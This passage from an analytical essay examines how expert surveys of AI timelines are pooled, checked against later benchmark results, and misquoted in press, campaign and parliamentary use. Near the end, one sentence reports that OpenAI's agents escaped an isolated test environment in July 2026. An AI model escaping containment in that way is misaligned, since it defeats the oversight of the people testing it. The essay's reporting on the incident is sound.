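A 50% date is only one point on a wave's forecast curve. An analyst can instead average the waves' probabilities for each calendar year, as ESPAI does with individual respondents. Because ESPAI uses the mean, weighting each wave's curve by its number of respondents gives the same result as pooling all respondents. This does not hold for the median, so anyone who prefers Adamczewski's median would need the individual answers from every wave.

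Press accounts of the 2024 wave give only the 50% date, so this example has to stop at 2023. The table uses gamma curves through the published 10% and 50% dates for 2016 and 2022. For 2023, which has more published points, it joins them with straight lines.

| Chance of HLMI by | 2016 wave | 2022 wave | 2023 wave | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 16% | 12% | 18% | 15% |
| 2047 | 36% | 35% | 50% | 40% |
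| 2060 | 49% | 50% | 56% | 52% |

The mean curve reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, while the plain average of the three dates is 2056. The difference comes from the 2023 curve, which climbs slowly after 50% and adds little probability in the 2050s. The gap can be much larger at other points. The 2023 FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, and that year would dominate an average with dates from other waves.

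Whole curves also reveal a correction that the 50% dates hide. The 2016 curve puts a chance of about 12% on HLMI arriving by December 2026. If it has not arrived by then, that part of the forecast is wrong, and the rest has to be scaled up:

F*(t) = (F(t) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now)),

where F is the original curve and F* is the corrected one. The 50% date of the 2016 wave then moves from 2061 to about 2068, and that of the 2022 wave from 2060 to about 2063. For the invented researcher in the first section, the same correction was only about three months, because that person had put just 1% on the first three years. An average over hundreds of people includes some who expected HLMI very soon, so it has much more probability in the early years. The formula treats the whole group as a single forecaster. If each respondent corrected their own curve first, the people who had expected HLMI soonest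 would change their dates most, and the result would be different.

### What published reviews have done

Reviews of AI surveys have mostly had to combine different questions as well as different years. In January 2015 AI Impacts brought together twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI, treating a few slightly different meanings of the term as the same. In the polling model, this sets the house effects of wording to zero, but those effects can be large. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median wait among the same people doubled when the question changed from 90% to 99% of paid tasks.

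*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses Müller and Bostrom's poll, the 2022 ESPAI wave and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) under one heading. It reports the 2047 date with its survey year instead of averaging it with other dates, so readers can take its age into account. It also warns that respondents may be unusually optimistic about the field and that question wording changes the results.

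The same review shows that a single pooled number would hide wide disagreement among experts. In LEAP, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. Both groups answered the same question in the same survey, so adjusting for survey age or house effects would not close the gap.

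## Old forecasts checked against what happened

Combining waves cannot show whether researchers were right. Every published ESPAI date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is at least fifteen years away. But respondents also gave dates for dozens of narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can be checked by late 2026.

### Poor when made, or overtaken later

A forecast that events have contradicted may have been poor from the start, because the forecaster overlooked evidence or reasoned badly, or it may have been sensible when it was made and become outdated through later developments. Asking the same people again corrects an outdated forecast, but people who reasoned badly may do so again.

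A single outcome doesn't show whether a forecast was bad or just unlucky. Even a perfect forecaster should see about half of all milestones arrive before their 50% dates. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. After an AI system apparently did so in September 2026, Todd (2026) called his estimate "woefully off" in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. But events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14. The result counts against his estimate mainly in comparison with other people's. If somebody had said 35% at the same time, the event would favor that person's view by five to one.

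Rival forecasts from the same period are useful evidence, because a low forecast looks poor even for its time if other people had already made a much better one from older data. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the best score at the end of that year on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Their median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to the research organization Epoch AI. In August 2025, when a model had already reached 24%, Todd forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel was more cautious than he was. However, the 421 were volunteers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so their forecasts would have looked good in any year of fast progress.

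Written reasons can also show whether a forecast missed because of an avoidable mistake or despite defensible reasoning. Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was defensible, even though the faster progress continued. He also overlooked that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, a mistake he could have avoided at the time. LEAP collects explanations from its panelists, but ESPAI's timing questions collect only numbers, so nobody can check its respondents' reasoning in this way.

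### Nine milestones

Grace and colleagues published the full wording of every task in the 2023 wave, but they show most of the dates only as points on a chart. Some of the dates below are therefore limits, inferred from the order of the points and the paper's text. The third column compares the wait for a 50% chance in the 2023 wave with that in the 2022 wave, among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format.

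| Task | 50% date, 2023 wave | Wait compared with 2022 | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, from a specification and examples | 2028 or earlier | 2.5 years shorter | Almost certainly |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2028 or earlier | 1.0 year shorter | Unsettled |
| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 2028 or earlier | 2.4 years shorter | Unsettled |
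| Build a website that handles payments, from specifications and without further human input | 2028 or earlier | Not asked in 2022 | Probably, if the site is small |
| Download an open-source language model and improve its score on a chosen benchmark by further training, without further human input | 2028 or earlier | Not asked in 2022 | Probably |
| Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | About 2030 | 6.1 years shorter | Unsettled |
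| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2033 or earlier | 2.9 years shorter | Probably |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals, and come up with the theorems too | 2040s | 0.1 years longer | Not shown |
| Solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones in mathematics, without further human input | 2050 | Not asked in 2022 | Claimed, not yet validated |

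Of the changes since 2022 in the table, only the novel's is clearly larger than chance would produce. The 2016 forecasts were 2020 for poker and 2024 for the Python code. Among 2016 respondents who gave years, the median answers work out to 2046 for the novel, 2051 for the Putnam and 2066 for the publishable theorems.

The 2016 forecast of when AI would write simple Python code, such as quicksort, held up well. Around the end of 2024, the best system solved 55% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and a new model soon solved 71.7%. These problems are much harder than sorting a list. Arguably, though, language models don't strictly meet the forecast's conditions, because the system was supposed to work only from a specification and a few examples, and these models have seen many versions of quicksort in their training data.

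The best evidence on training a language model further is RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. One is to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model. Epoch AI reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. That score is an average over five of the seven problems, so it doesn't prove success at fine-tuning GPT-2. The benchmark also supplies starting code, which the survey's task doesn't mention. Still, the 2023 respondents' date was probably a few years too late.

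The evidence on payment sites is less direct. According to Todd, by April 2026 AI systems could succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person three hours. A programmer might connect a small shop to an existing payment service in that time, but not build a large retailer's website.

In mathematics, the forecasts were far too late. The median 2016 respondent expected AI to do well in the Putnam in 2051. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that a Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42, the gold-medal standard, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is for school students, so that score alone doesn't show that AI could do well in the Putnam. But FrontierMath is much harder, and Todd puts the best score on it at 94% by September 2026. An AI system that can do this would very likely do well in the Putnam.

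The forecast for an unsolved problem had the largest error. It was 2050 in the 2023 wave and, according to Todd, about 2054 in the December 2024 wave. Over the same fourteen months, the HLMI date moved five years earlier. Todd presents 2054 as the median estimate of more than 1,000 researchers, but in 2023 each respondent forecast only four tasks, and each task received around 250 estimates from a sample of 2,778. At the same rate, the 2054 date would be based on estimates from about 140 people.

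In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that mathematicians have not formally validated it and that doing so could take several years. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, though the article he links in *The Economist* reports this as OpenAI's claim. The survey's task requires solving only one long-standing problem, so if the Navier–Stokes proof failed, one suitable result among the others would still be enough, provided it held up.

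None of this meets the task on publishable theorems, which also requires the machine to decide what to prove. The 2023 respondents expected machines to do that task a little sooner than they would solve a famous problem, but events so far suggest the opposite order.

### Where "feasible" leaves room for judgment

ESPAI counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so the date of feasibility is earlier than the date of the success. If OpenAI's September 2026 result is correct, the company could evidently have solved the task within a year of September 2025, so the task was feasible by then. Nine months earlier, researchers had forecast that it was three decades away.

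The definition gives little help when nobody has demonstrated a task. The poker task could be feasible without any laboratory entering the World Series of Poker, and one tournament involves so much luck that a single win or loss would prove little. "Good enough" for the best-seller list is also hard to judge, since sales depend on the author's name and the publisher's advertising as well as the writing. A blind test with experienced listeners would work for the song, but people would have to agree on the artist and on who counts as experienced.

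The definition also makes it easier to prove a forecast too late than too early. A demonstration before the forecast date proves that the forecast was too late, but if the date passes without one, somebody can always argue that a laboratory could have done the task and didn't bother. A list of settled ESPAI milestones will therefore contain more forecasts that were visibly too late than visibly too early, even if researchers err equally often in both directions.

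### Forecasts with a score attached

Forecasts of benchmark results avoid this problem because the scores are public. In LEAP's fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best result on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, about five years ahead of the forecast. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The two scores may be for different models or different sets of problems, since the benchmark's problems change over time, but both are far above the 14% expected for 2026.

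According to a reader's comment under the institute's report, the set contained only 15 problems. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three. The median forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to two solved problems, but GPT-5.2 solved five. Doubling from one to two in a year was a reasonable guess, and with so few problems a single good model can change the score a lot. The 2030 forecast is harder to defend, because it allowed five years for one model to solve five problems when the existing models had already solved three between them. The institute had also reported in September 2025 that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

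Epoch AI's review covers a survey that the website AI Digest ran with 421 volunteers. Most of them had heard of it through X or a newsletter. Of the 73% who claimed some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less.

| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Python software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
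| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The volunteers forecast benchmark scores fairly well, though they overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified and clearly underestimated the one on Cybench. Some thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores. The volunteers also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

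The revenue forecast has both faults. The questionnaire's $4.7 billion starting value was out of date because its OpenAI figure came from August 2024. The correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year, and tripling the correct total gives $19.2 billion. The old starting value therefore explains roughly $3 billion of the $14 billion miss. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold, which the earlier trend gave little reason to expect.

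Todd's scoring in October 2026 covers a longer period and more groups. He finds that the public and the superforecasters underestimated progress most, and that AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Three of Todd's own five LEAP forecasts were within the range he had given, and two were much too low. About half of his informal March 2025 expectations for 2026 were on track, and about half were too slow.

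Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks they were only slightly so. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead took between six and 18 months. By that rule, the delay was at most 12 months, but the wait was up to three times as long as predicted. The delay could be longer for a forecast ten years ahead.

Todd is assessing a debate in which he has taken a side, since he wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. He does report results that go the other way. He and most other forecasters expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, which he says was correct. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

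### Have researchers been too slow?

Survey forecasts of AI progress in mathematics and programming since 2024 have missed by a wide margin, and nearly all of them were too low. The errors come from several separate surveys, but they are less independent than that suggests, because one unexpectedly fast year makes every forecast for that year too low. The Forecasting Research Institute also reported earlier underestimates, which make a single fast year a less likely explanation.

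The case that forecasts are too slow in general is weaker. Few of the scored forecasters resemble ESPAI's respondents. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, and the AI Digest volunteers were mostly early in their careers. The questions are also selective, because forecasters prefer topics with a clear score, and a clear score makes it easier to train AI systems. Epoch AI makes a related point about RE-Bench, whose tasks are tidier and give quicker feedback than much real research.

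Some older forecasts may have been too early. In 2016 the median respondent gave truck driving an even chance of being automated within ten years, by mid-2026, and later respondents gave later dates. The dates for surgeons, retail salespeople and most of the narrower tasks also moved later. These shifts are weak evidence, because ESPAI's method can make a task AI has already achieved look postponed, though that doesn't explain the shift for surgeons.

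Individuals have made bolder errors. By early September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known public forecasts and counted four as misses. One was a forecast it attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The other three misses were forecasts that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site collects what it calls the loudest predictions, which are likely to be extreme. It also counts a forecast as a miss even if the event happens soon after the predicted date, so its results can be consistent with Todd's finding that company leaders predicted events only a little too early.

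It is also unclear whether superforecasters are generally worse than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so experts could still be more accurate on the AI questions.

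### Short-term success and the HLMI date

The volunteers in the AI Digest survey had a median HLMI date of 2030, and their benchmark forecasts were about right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says this would "naively" put the world roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. The article also gives a reason to doubt this, since people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Epoch AI adds that the second group did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

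The standard rule for updating on evidence, Bayes' theorem, shows why this matters:

new odds of early HLMI = old odds × (chance of these results if HLMI is early ÷ chance of these results if HLMI is late).

A benchmark result is strong evidence about when HLMI will arrive only if people who expect it early and people who expect it late gave that result very different probabilities. Suppose a reader thinks early and late HLMI are equally likely. If people who expect it early had given the observed scores a 40% chance, and people who expect it late had given them 35%, the reader's probability of early HLMI rises only from 50% to 53%.

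Forecasters often disagree about what benchmark gains mean for AGI dates. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Someone with Erdil's view can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think they are weak evidence that AI can do whole jobs, so the 2025 scores give them no reason to change their date. Someone whose late date rested on expecting slow progress in mathematics or programming should move it earlier.

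The two articles also differ in how they describe the question the volunteers answered. The AI Futures Project defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, while Epoch AI gives the ESPAI wording, which covers every task. Success in mathematics and coding is more relevant to the narrower, cognitive version.

ESPAI's own dates make it even harder to infer an earlier HLMI date from the success in mathematics. In December 2024, as in 2023, respondents expected HLMI (2042) before the solution of a famous mathematics problem (about 2054), so they cannot have based their HLMI date on their dates for single tasks. The success shows that one supposedly late obstacle came early, but not how many years to subtract from 2042. HLMI also requires physical skills, such as installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which the 2023 respondents did not expect machines to do within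 ten years. A machine that could do this would be stronger evidence for an early HLMI date than another mathematical proof, because people who expect HLMI late are more likely to have predicted that machines would fail at this task.

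## How old results were quoted in the press, campaigns and policy

AI systems have reached many milestones earlier than the surveys forecast, but writers still quote the surveys' headline numbers years later. The 2016 wave became known for "45 years", the 2022 wave for the claim that half of researchers see a 10% chance of extinction, and the 2023 wave for "2047" and "5%". Some of the late quotations were badly misleading because the numbers were old. Others misled readers because the writer had changed the question or left out a second result.

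### "45 years"

According to AI Impacts, the paper on the 2016 wave was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Its abstract forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in a number of years without giving a starting year, so anyone who quoted the forecast later had to supply one.

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), which announced the second wave, compared the old and new forecasts by the number of years remaining. It gave the old forecast as 2061, "or 45 years out", and the new one as 37 years, and said the timeline had become about eight years shorter. Six of those eight years had passed between the two surveys. The forecast date had moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059, the figure Grace had then, so a reader who took the eight years as a change in the experts' views would have overestimated that change fourfold.

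The 2016 survey's date for full automation of labor (FAOL) changed even when the same researchers cited it. The original paper gave 2138, but the journal paper on the 2023 wave, by Grace and colleagues, gives 2136. The rounded number seems to have replaced the calculated one, since the original abstract rounded the figure to 120 years, and adding that to 2016 gives 2136. The two-year difference hardly matters for a date so far away.

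A much larger error appears in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (February 2025), which gives 2061 as the finding of a survey of thousands of authors. That date comes from the 2016 wave, which had 352 respondents and was almost nine years old by then. The 2023 wave did survey thousands of authors, nearly eight times as many, and its date was 2047. The paper's date was 14 years later than the newest published forecast and 19 years later than the one from December 2024, which AI Impacts had collected but not yet released.

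### "Half of AI researchers"

In spring 2023 Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made one result of the 2022 wave the main argument of a popular talk, saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they cannot control AI. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) collects other versions. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction. The historian Yuval Noah Harari referred in the *New York Times* to more than 700 academics. BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, left out the 10%.

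These claims draw on two versions of the survey's question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. According to Sundin, 162 people answered the version about human inability to control AI, and 81 of them said 10% or more. The general version had 149 answers and a median of 5%. Harris kept the part about control but left out disempowerment. Tegmark left out both, so his sentence describes the general question but uses the figure from the control question. Harari's figure of 700 is the size of the whole sample, not the number who answered either question.

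Sundin objected mainly that so few people had answered. AI Impacts had written to 4,271 researchers, so 162 answers is a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that it assigns question versions at random, so the smaller group answering one version still represents everyone who took part.

The reply is right about the arithmetic. Sundin's 4% comes from multiplying the 17% of people contacted who responded by the 22% of respondents who answered this version. The 17% can bias the result because people chose whether to respond, but the 22% only makes it less precise if respondents were assigned to versions at random. By Sundin's method, an election poll of 1,000 people in a country of 50 million voters would have a response rate of 0.002%. Of the 162 people who answered this version, 81 said 10% or more, which gives a 95% range of about 42% to 58% for that share.

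However, the FAQ's detailed counts are for 2023, when 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions. In 2022 the two versions had 311 answers between them, while 536 people reached the end of the questionnaire. The median could be biased if many of the other 225 saw a version and skipped it, but not if they never saw either one. This doubt matters less because the 2023 wave repeated the question about control with nearly complete coverage, and the median was again 10%.

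Sundin's other points hold up better. He noted that campaigners had picked the version with the higher median, and that the respondents were authors from just two conferences. He also pointed to the question about HLMI's long-run effects. Of the 559 people who answered it, 50 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or higher, and 110 put the chance of an extremely good outcome that high. Someone looking for good news could have written an equally striking headline from the same survey.

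People quoting the claim often asked whether you would board an airplane if half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Sundin objected that nobody has built this airplane or drawn a blueprint for it. The AI estimate may also go out of date sooner, because researchers judging a machine that nobody has designed may change their figure with every new system, while engineers who have tested a finished airplane have little reason to change theirs next year.

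The median answer to the general question rose to 10% in December 2024, so Tegmark's sentence, which was wrong about the 2022 answers, roughly fits the newer ones. People who repeated it in 2025 were about right, though they could not have known that.

### "2047" and "5%"

Many articles on the 2023 wave appeared within days of its release in January 2024, when the answers were under three months old. They show that a recent result can lose as much information when quoted as an old one.

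Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, reported a "mean prediction" of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome, but 5% was the median and the mean was 16.2%. A median of 5% means only that half of the respondents gave at least that much. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* had already warned, about the 2022 answers, that "median 5%" does not mean that 5% of people expect the worst. Nearly half of those respondents had given the worst outcome a probability of 10% or more.

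In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. "Researchers see a 5% risk" and "half of researchers see a 10% risk" can therefore describe almost the same answers. Writers who quote only one make researchers look calmer or more alarmed than the full range of answers does.

Some press reports also got the survey's dates wrong or left them out. Gizmodo dated the study to December, though the researchers had collected the answers in October. In September 2024, TIME's article *Katja Grace* mentioned only the January release. It also reported that the 10% date for machines outperforming humans in "almost every task", 2027, was a decade earlier than in the previous survey, when it was only two years earlier, down from 2029. The 50% date for the same milestone and the 10% date for FAOL had each moved by 13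 years, so the writer may have confused these figures.

Some critics thought the questions invited alarming headlines. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had read the questions and declined to take part. Some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist one day, which not every researcher accepts. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the organizers had left out conferences on AI ethics. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider existential risk a concern.

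Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to one of the two kinds of extinction question. The 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome is conditional on HLMI, so a writer who reports it as the chance of disaster from AI drops the condition. The 5% on the general question is not conditional. The two figures are easy to confuse because they are equal.

### Published again in October 2025

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper on the 2023 wave in October 2025, two years after the answers came in and 21 months after the preprint. On 24 October the business news site PYMNTS reported in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* that researchers had released the survey "this month", and the article does not mention 2023.

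It also called the survey the largest to date, which was no longer true. A week later, AI Impacts noted that the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger and described its own as the largest "at the time".

PYMNTS reported that the forecast had moved 13 years earlier since 2022, but did not say when the new answers were collected. A reader who assumed October 2025 would have spread the shift over more than three years and concluded that the forecast was moving earlier by about four years per calendar year. The shift took 15 months, a rate of about ten years per calendar year, and the next wave showed a much slower shift. The missing date also made the 10% chance by 2027 misleading, because 2027 was about four years away when respondents answered but two years away for PYMNTS's readers.

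The article included the FAOL date of 2116, which most accounts leave out, but it explained the gap between 2047 and 2116 as a lag between technical feasibility and "societal transformation". Both questions asked respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, so their definitions don't support that explanation.

In 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* cited the forecast again, as a study published in October 2025. That date is correct for the journal version, but the article did not mention that the answers were collected in autumn 2023, before GPT-4o and the reasoning models were released.

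Grace and colleagues are hardly to blame for confusion about when their surveys took place. The preprint's abstract opened with the size of the survey, while the journal abstract opens with "In October 2023". But academic citations usually give the year of publication, so the 2023 answers appear as "Grace et al. 2024" in papers that cite the preprint and as 2025 in papers that cite the journal. The 2016 answers likewise became "Grace et al. 2018". In their own review of earlier surveys, Grace and colleagues avoid the problem by listing the year in which each team asked its questions, with the citation in brackets. Müller and Bostrom's poll, for example, is listed under 2012/13 with a 2016 citation.

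### What language models repeat

People can now also get survey results indirectly by asking a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, dated 16 November 2026, used the general extinction question from the 2023 wave word for word. It put the question to the models on 6 November, five times at each reasoning setting and without web access, and 241 models gave usable answers. The study compares these answers with those of the researchers in the 2023 wave. Its reference list does not include the December 2024 wave, which AI Impacts had published about two months earlier.

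The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. According to the study, the models probably did not produce their answers independently, and the answers may reflect their training data, including published expert polls, and choices developers made when aligning them. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters. The study warns that the models may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

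If the models are repeating poll results, it is unclear which ones. Neither the researchers' median nor their mean from 2023 matches the models' median of 10%. The December 2024 median does, but half of the models came out before 5 March 2026, and that result did not become public until six months after that date. Newer models also did not give higher estimates than older ones. The 10% could come from the widely repeated claim about half of AI researchers, from individual experts' public estimates, or from a mix of sources. The study proposes withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes.

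If the comparison used the 2024 wave, the models' median would match the researchers', but the difference in spread would remain. The blogger Richard Hanania, who wrote about the newer wave in September 2026 and gave its date, reports that the middle half of researchers' answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

### Research papers that cite old waves

Other papers cited old waves in different ways. In May 2024, four months after the 2023 results came out, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* cited the 5% figure for an "extremely bad" outcome from the 2022 wave. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cited the 2023 wave without any number, as evidence that many researchers think losing control of AI could end in extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave the median, the mean and the number of people who answered the question, and named the time gap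 as one reason for caution.

| Citing work | Wave cited | Age of the answers | Effect of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, May 2024 | 2022 | 22 months | None: the 2023 median was also 5% |
| *Why do Experts Disagree*, February 2025 | 2016 | 8 years 8 months | A date 14 years later than the newest published one |
| *Superintelligent Agents*, February 2025 | 2023 | 16 months | None: the claim needs no exact number |
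| *Views on AI Existential Risk*, March 2026 | 2023 | 29 months | Small: newer answers close 5 points of a 45-point gap |
| *Large language models*, November 2026 | 2023 | 37 months | The gap between the medians disappears |

The age of a survey result does not reliably predict how much harm quoting it does. The oldest results did the most harm, but the 2022 figure on extremely bad outcomes did none when quoted 22 months later, because opinion on that question had not changed. The 2022 date for HLMI would have been 13 years off if quoted in the same month.

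### Parliament and international reports

Policymakers have also relied on expert opinion about AI, though not always on surveys. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI safe and controllable. None of its 44 notes refers to a survey of AI researchers. On the likelihood of losing control of AI, the briefing relies mostly on the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned, and on a later update to that report.

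An earlier edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), says that little research assesses the risk of losing control, so expert opinion can offer some guidance but cannot replace research. As an example of such opinion, it cites the May 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which several hundred AI researchers signed, and notes that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control.

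That caution was missing from the Lords debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). One speaker began with a warning by the head of MI5, the British security service, about AI systems that may evade human control, and said the warning followed on from the 2023 statement. The speaker also cited the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

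A few weeks later, on 3 February, a minister told the Lords that "some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030". The next speaker in the Parallel Parliament (2026) transcript, Baroness Berger, thanked the minister for confirming that superintelligent AI "is expected to emerge" within about two years. Her version left out "some experts", replaced "could" with "is expected to", and shortened the timeline from four years to about two.

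| Document | Expert opinion used | Age | Date given? | What it supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim international report, May 2024 | 2023 extinction statement | 1 year | Not in the passage | Some researchers take extreme risks seriously |
| Lords Library briefing, for 8 January 2026 | International report and its update | 12 and 3 months | Yes, in the notes | Current systems cannot undermine human control; future risk is uncertain |
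| Lords debate, 8 January 2026 | 2023 extinction statement | 31 months | No | Extinction risk should be the top global priority |
| The same debate | One chief executive's estimate | Unknown | No | Companies race despite known risks |
| Minister's answer, 3 February 2026 | "Some experts" | Unknown | No | The value of the AI Security Institute, a government testing body |

The signed statement has aged best because it contains no probability or year that could become outdated. For the same reason, a legislator can't learn from it how likely extinction is or when to expect trouble. The briefing's sentence that current systems cannot undermine human control is more likely to become outdated. It had good sources in January 2026, but in July OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, and anyone who repeats the sentence now would have to address that incident.

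A dated survey result would have made the minister's answer more informative. On the 2023 curve, the chance of HLMI by 2030 is about 18%. "Researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave this roughly a one in five chance by 2030" would have supported the same policy and been less likely to be read as an expectation. The minister may have meant a weaker milestone than HLMI, which is another reason to specify the survey question.

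### How to cite a dated survey

Most of the errors above would not have survived a few simple rules.

1. Give the month and year when people answered. If the publication year differs, the citation can carry it.
2. Give forecasts as calendar years. "In 45 years" goes wrong as soon as somebody copies it.
3. Keep the conditions and the full outcome. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is longer than "extinction" because it covers more.
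4. Report how many people answered that particular question, and whether the organizers chose them at random. Give the response rate for the survey as a whole.
5. Add the result of the sister question: FAOL beside HLMI, the general extinction question beside the one about control.
6. Say whether the number is a median or a mean, and show the spread.
7. Look for a later wave, including one that the organizers have fielded but not published.
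8. Compare a change between waves with the time between the fieldwork, and don't mix waves that different teams processed in different ways.

A writer who can't find a newer wave can still use an old one if the claim doesn't depend on the results being current. Every wave has supported the claim that "many researchers take this risk seriously." By 2025, however, it was no longer safe to write that "researchers now expect HLMI by 2047," because that forecast came from an earlier wave.

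| Short version | Version that can be checked later |
|---|---|
| "45 years" | In a survey of 352 machine-learning authors in May and June 2016, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 and of full automation of labor by 2138. |
| "Half of researchers give a 10% chance of extinction" | In summer 2022, half of the 162 machine-learning authors who answered put at least 10% on human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from inability to control AI. The median of 149 others, asked about AI in general, was 5%. |
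| "2047" and "5%" | In October 2023, the aggregate forecast of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 (1,714 answers) and of full automation of labor by 2116 (774 answers). For extinction or similar, the median was 5% and the mean 16% (1,321 answers). |

A headline can fit "2042 or 2098, depending on the wording", though not sentences like these. The article's first paragraph can add that researchers answered in December 2024.
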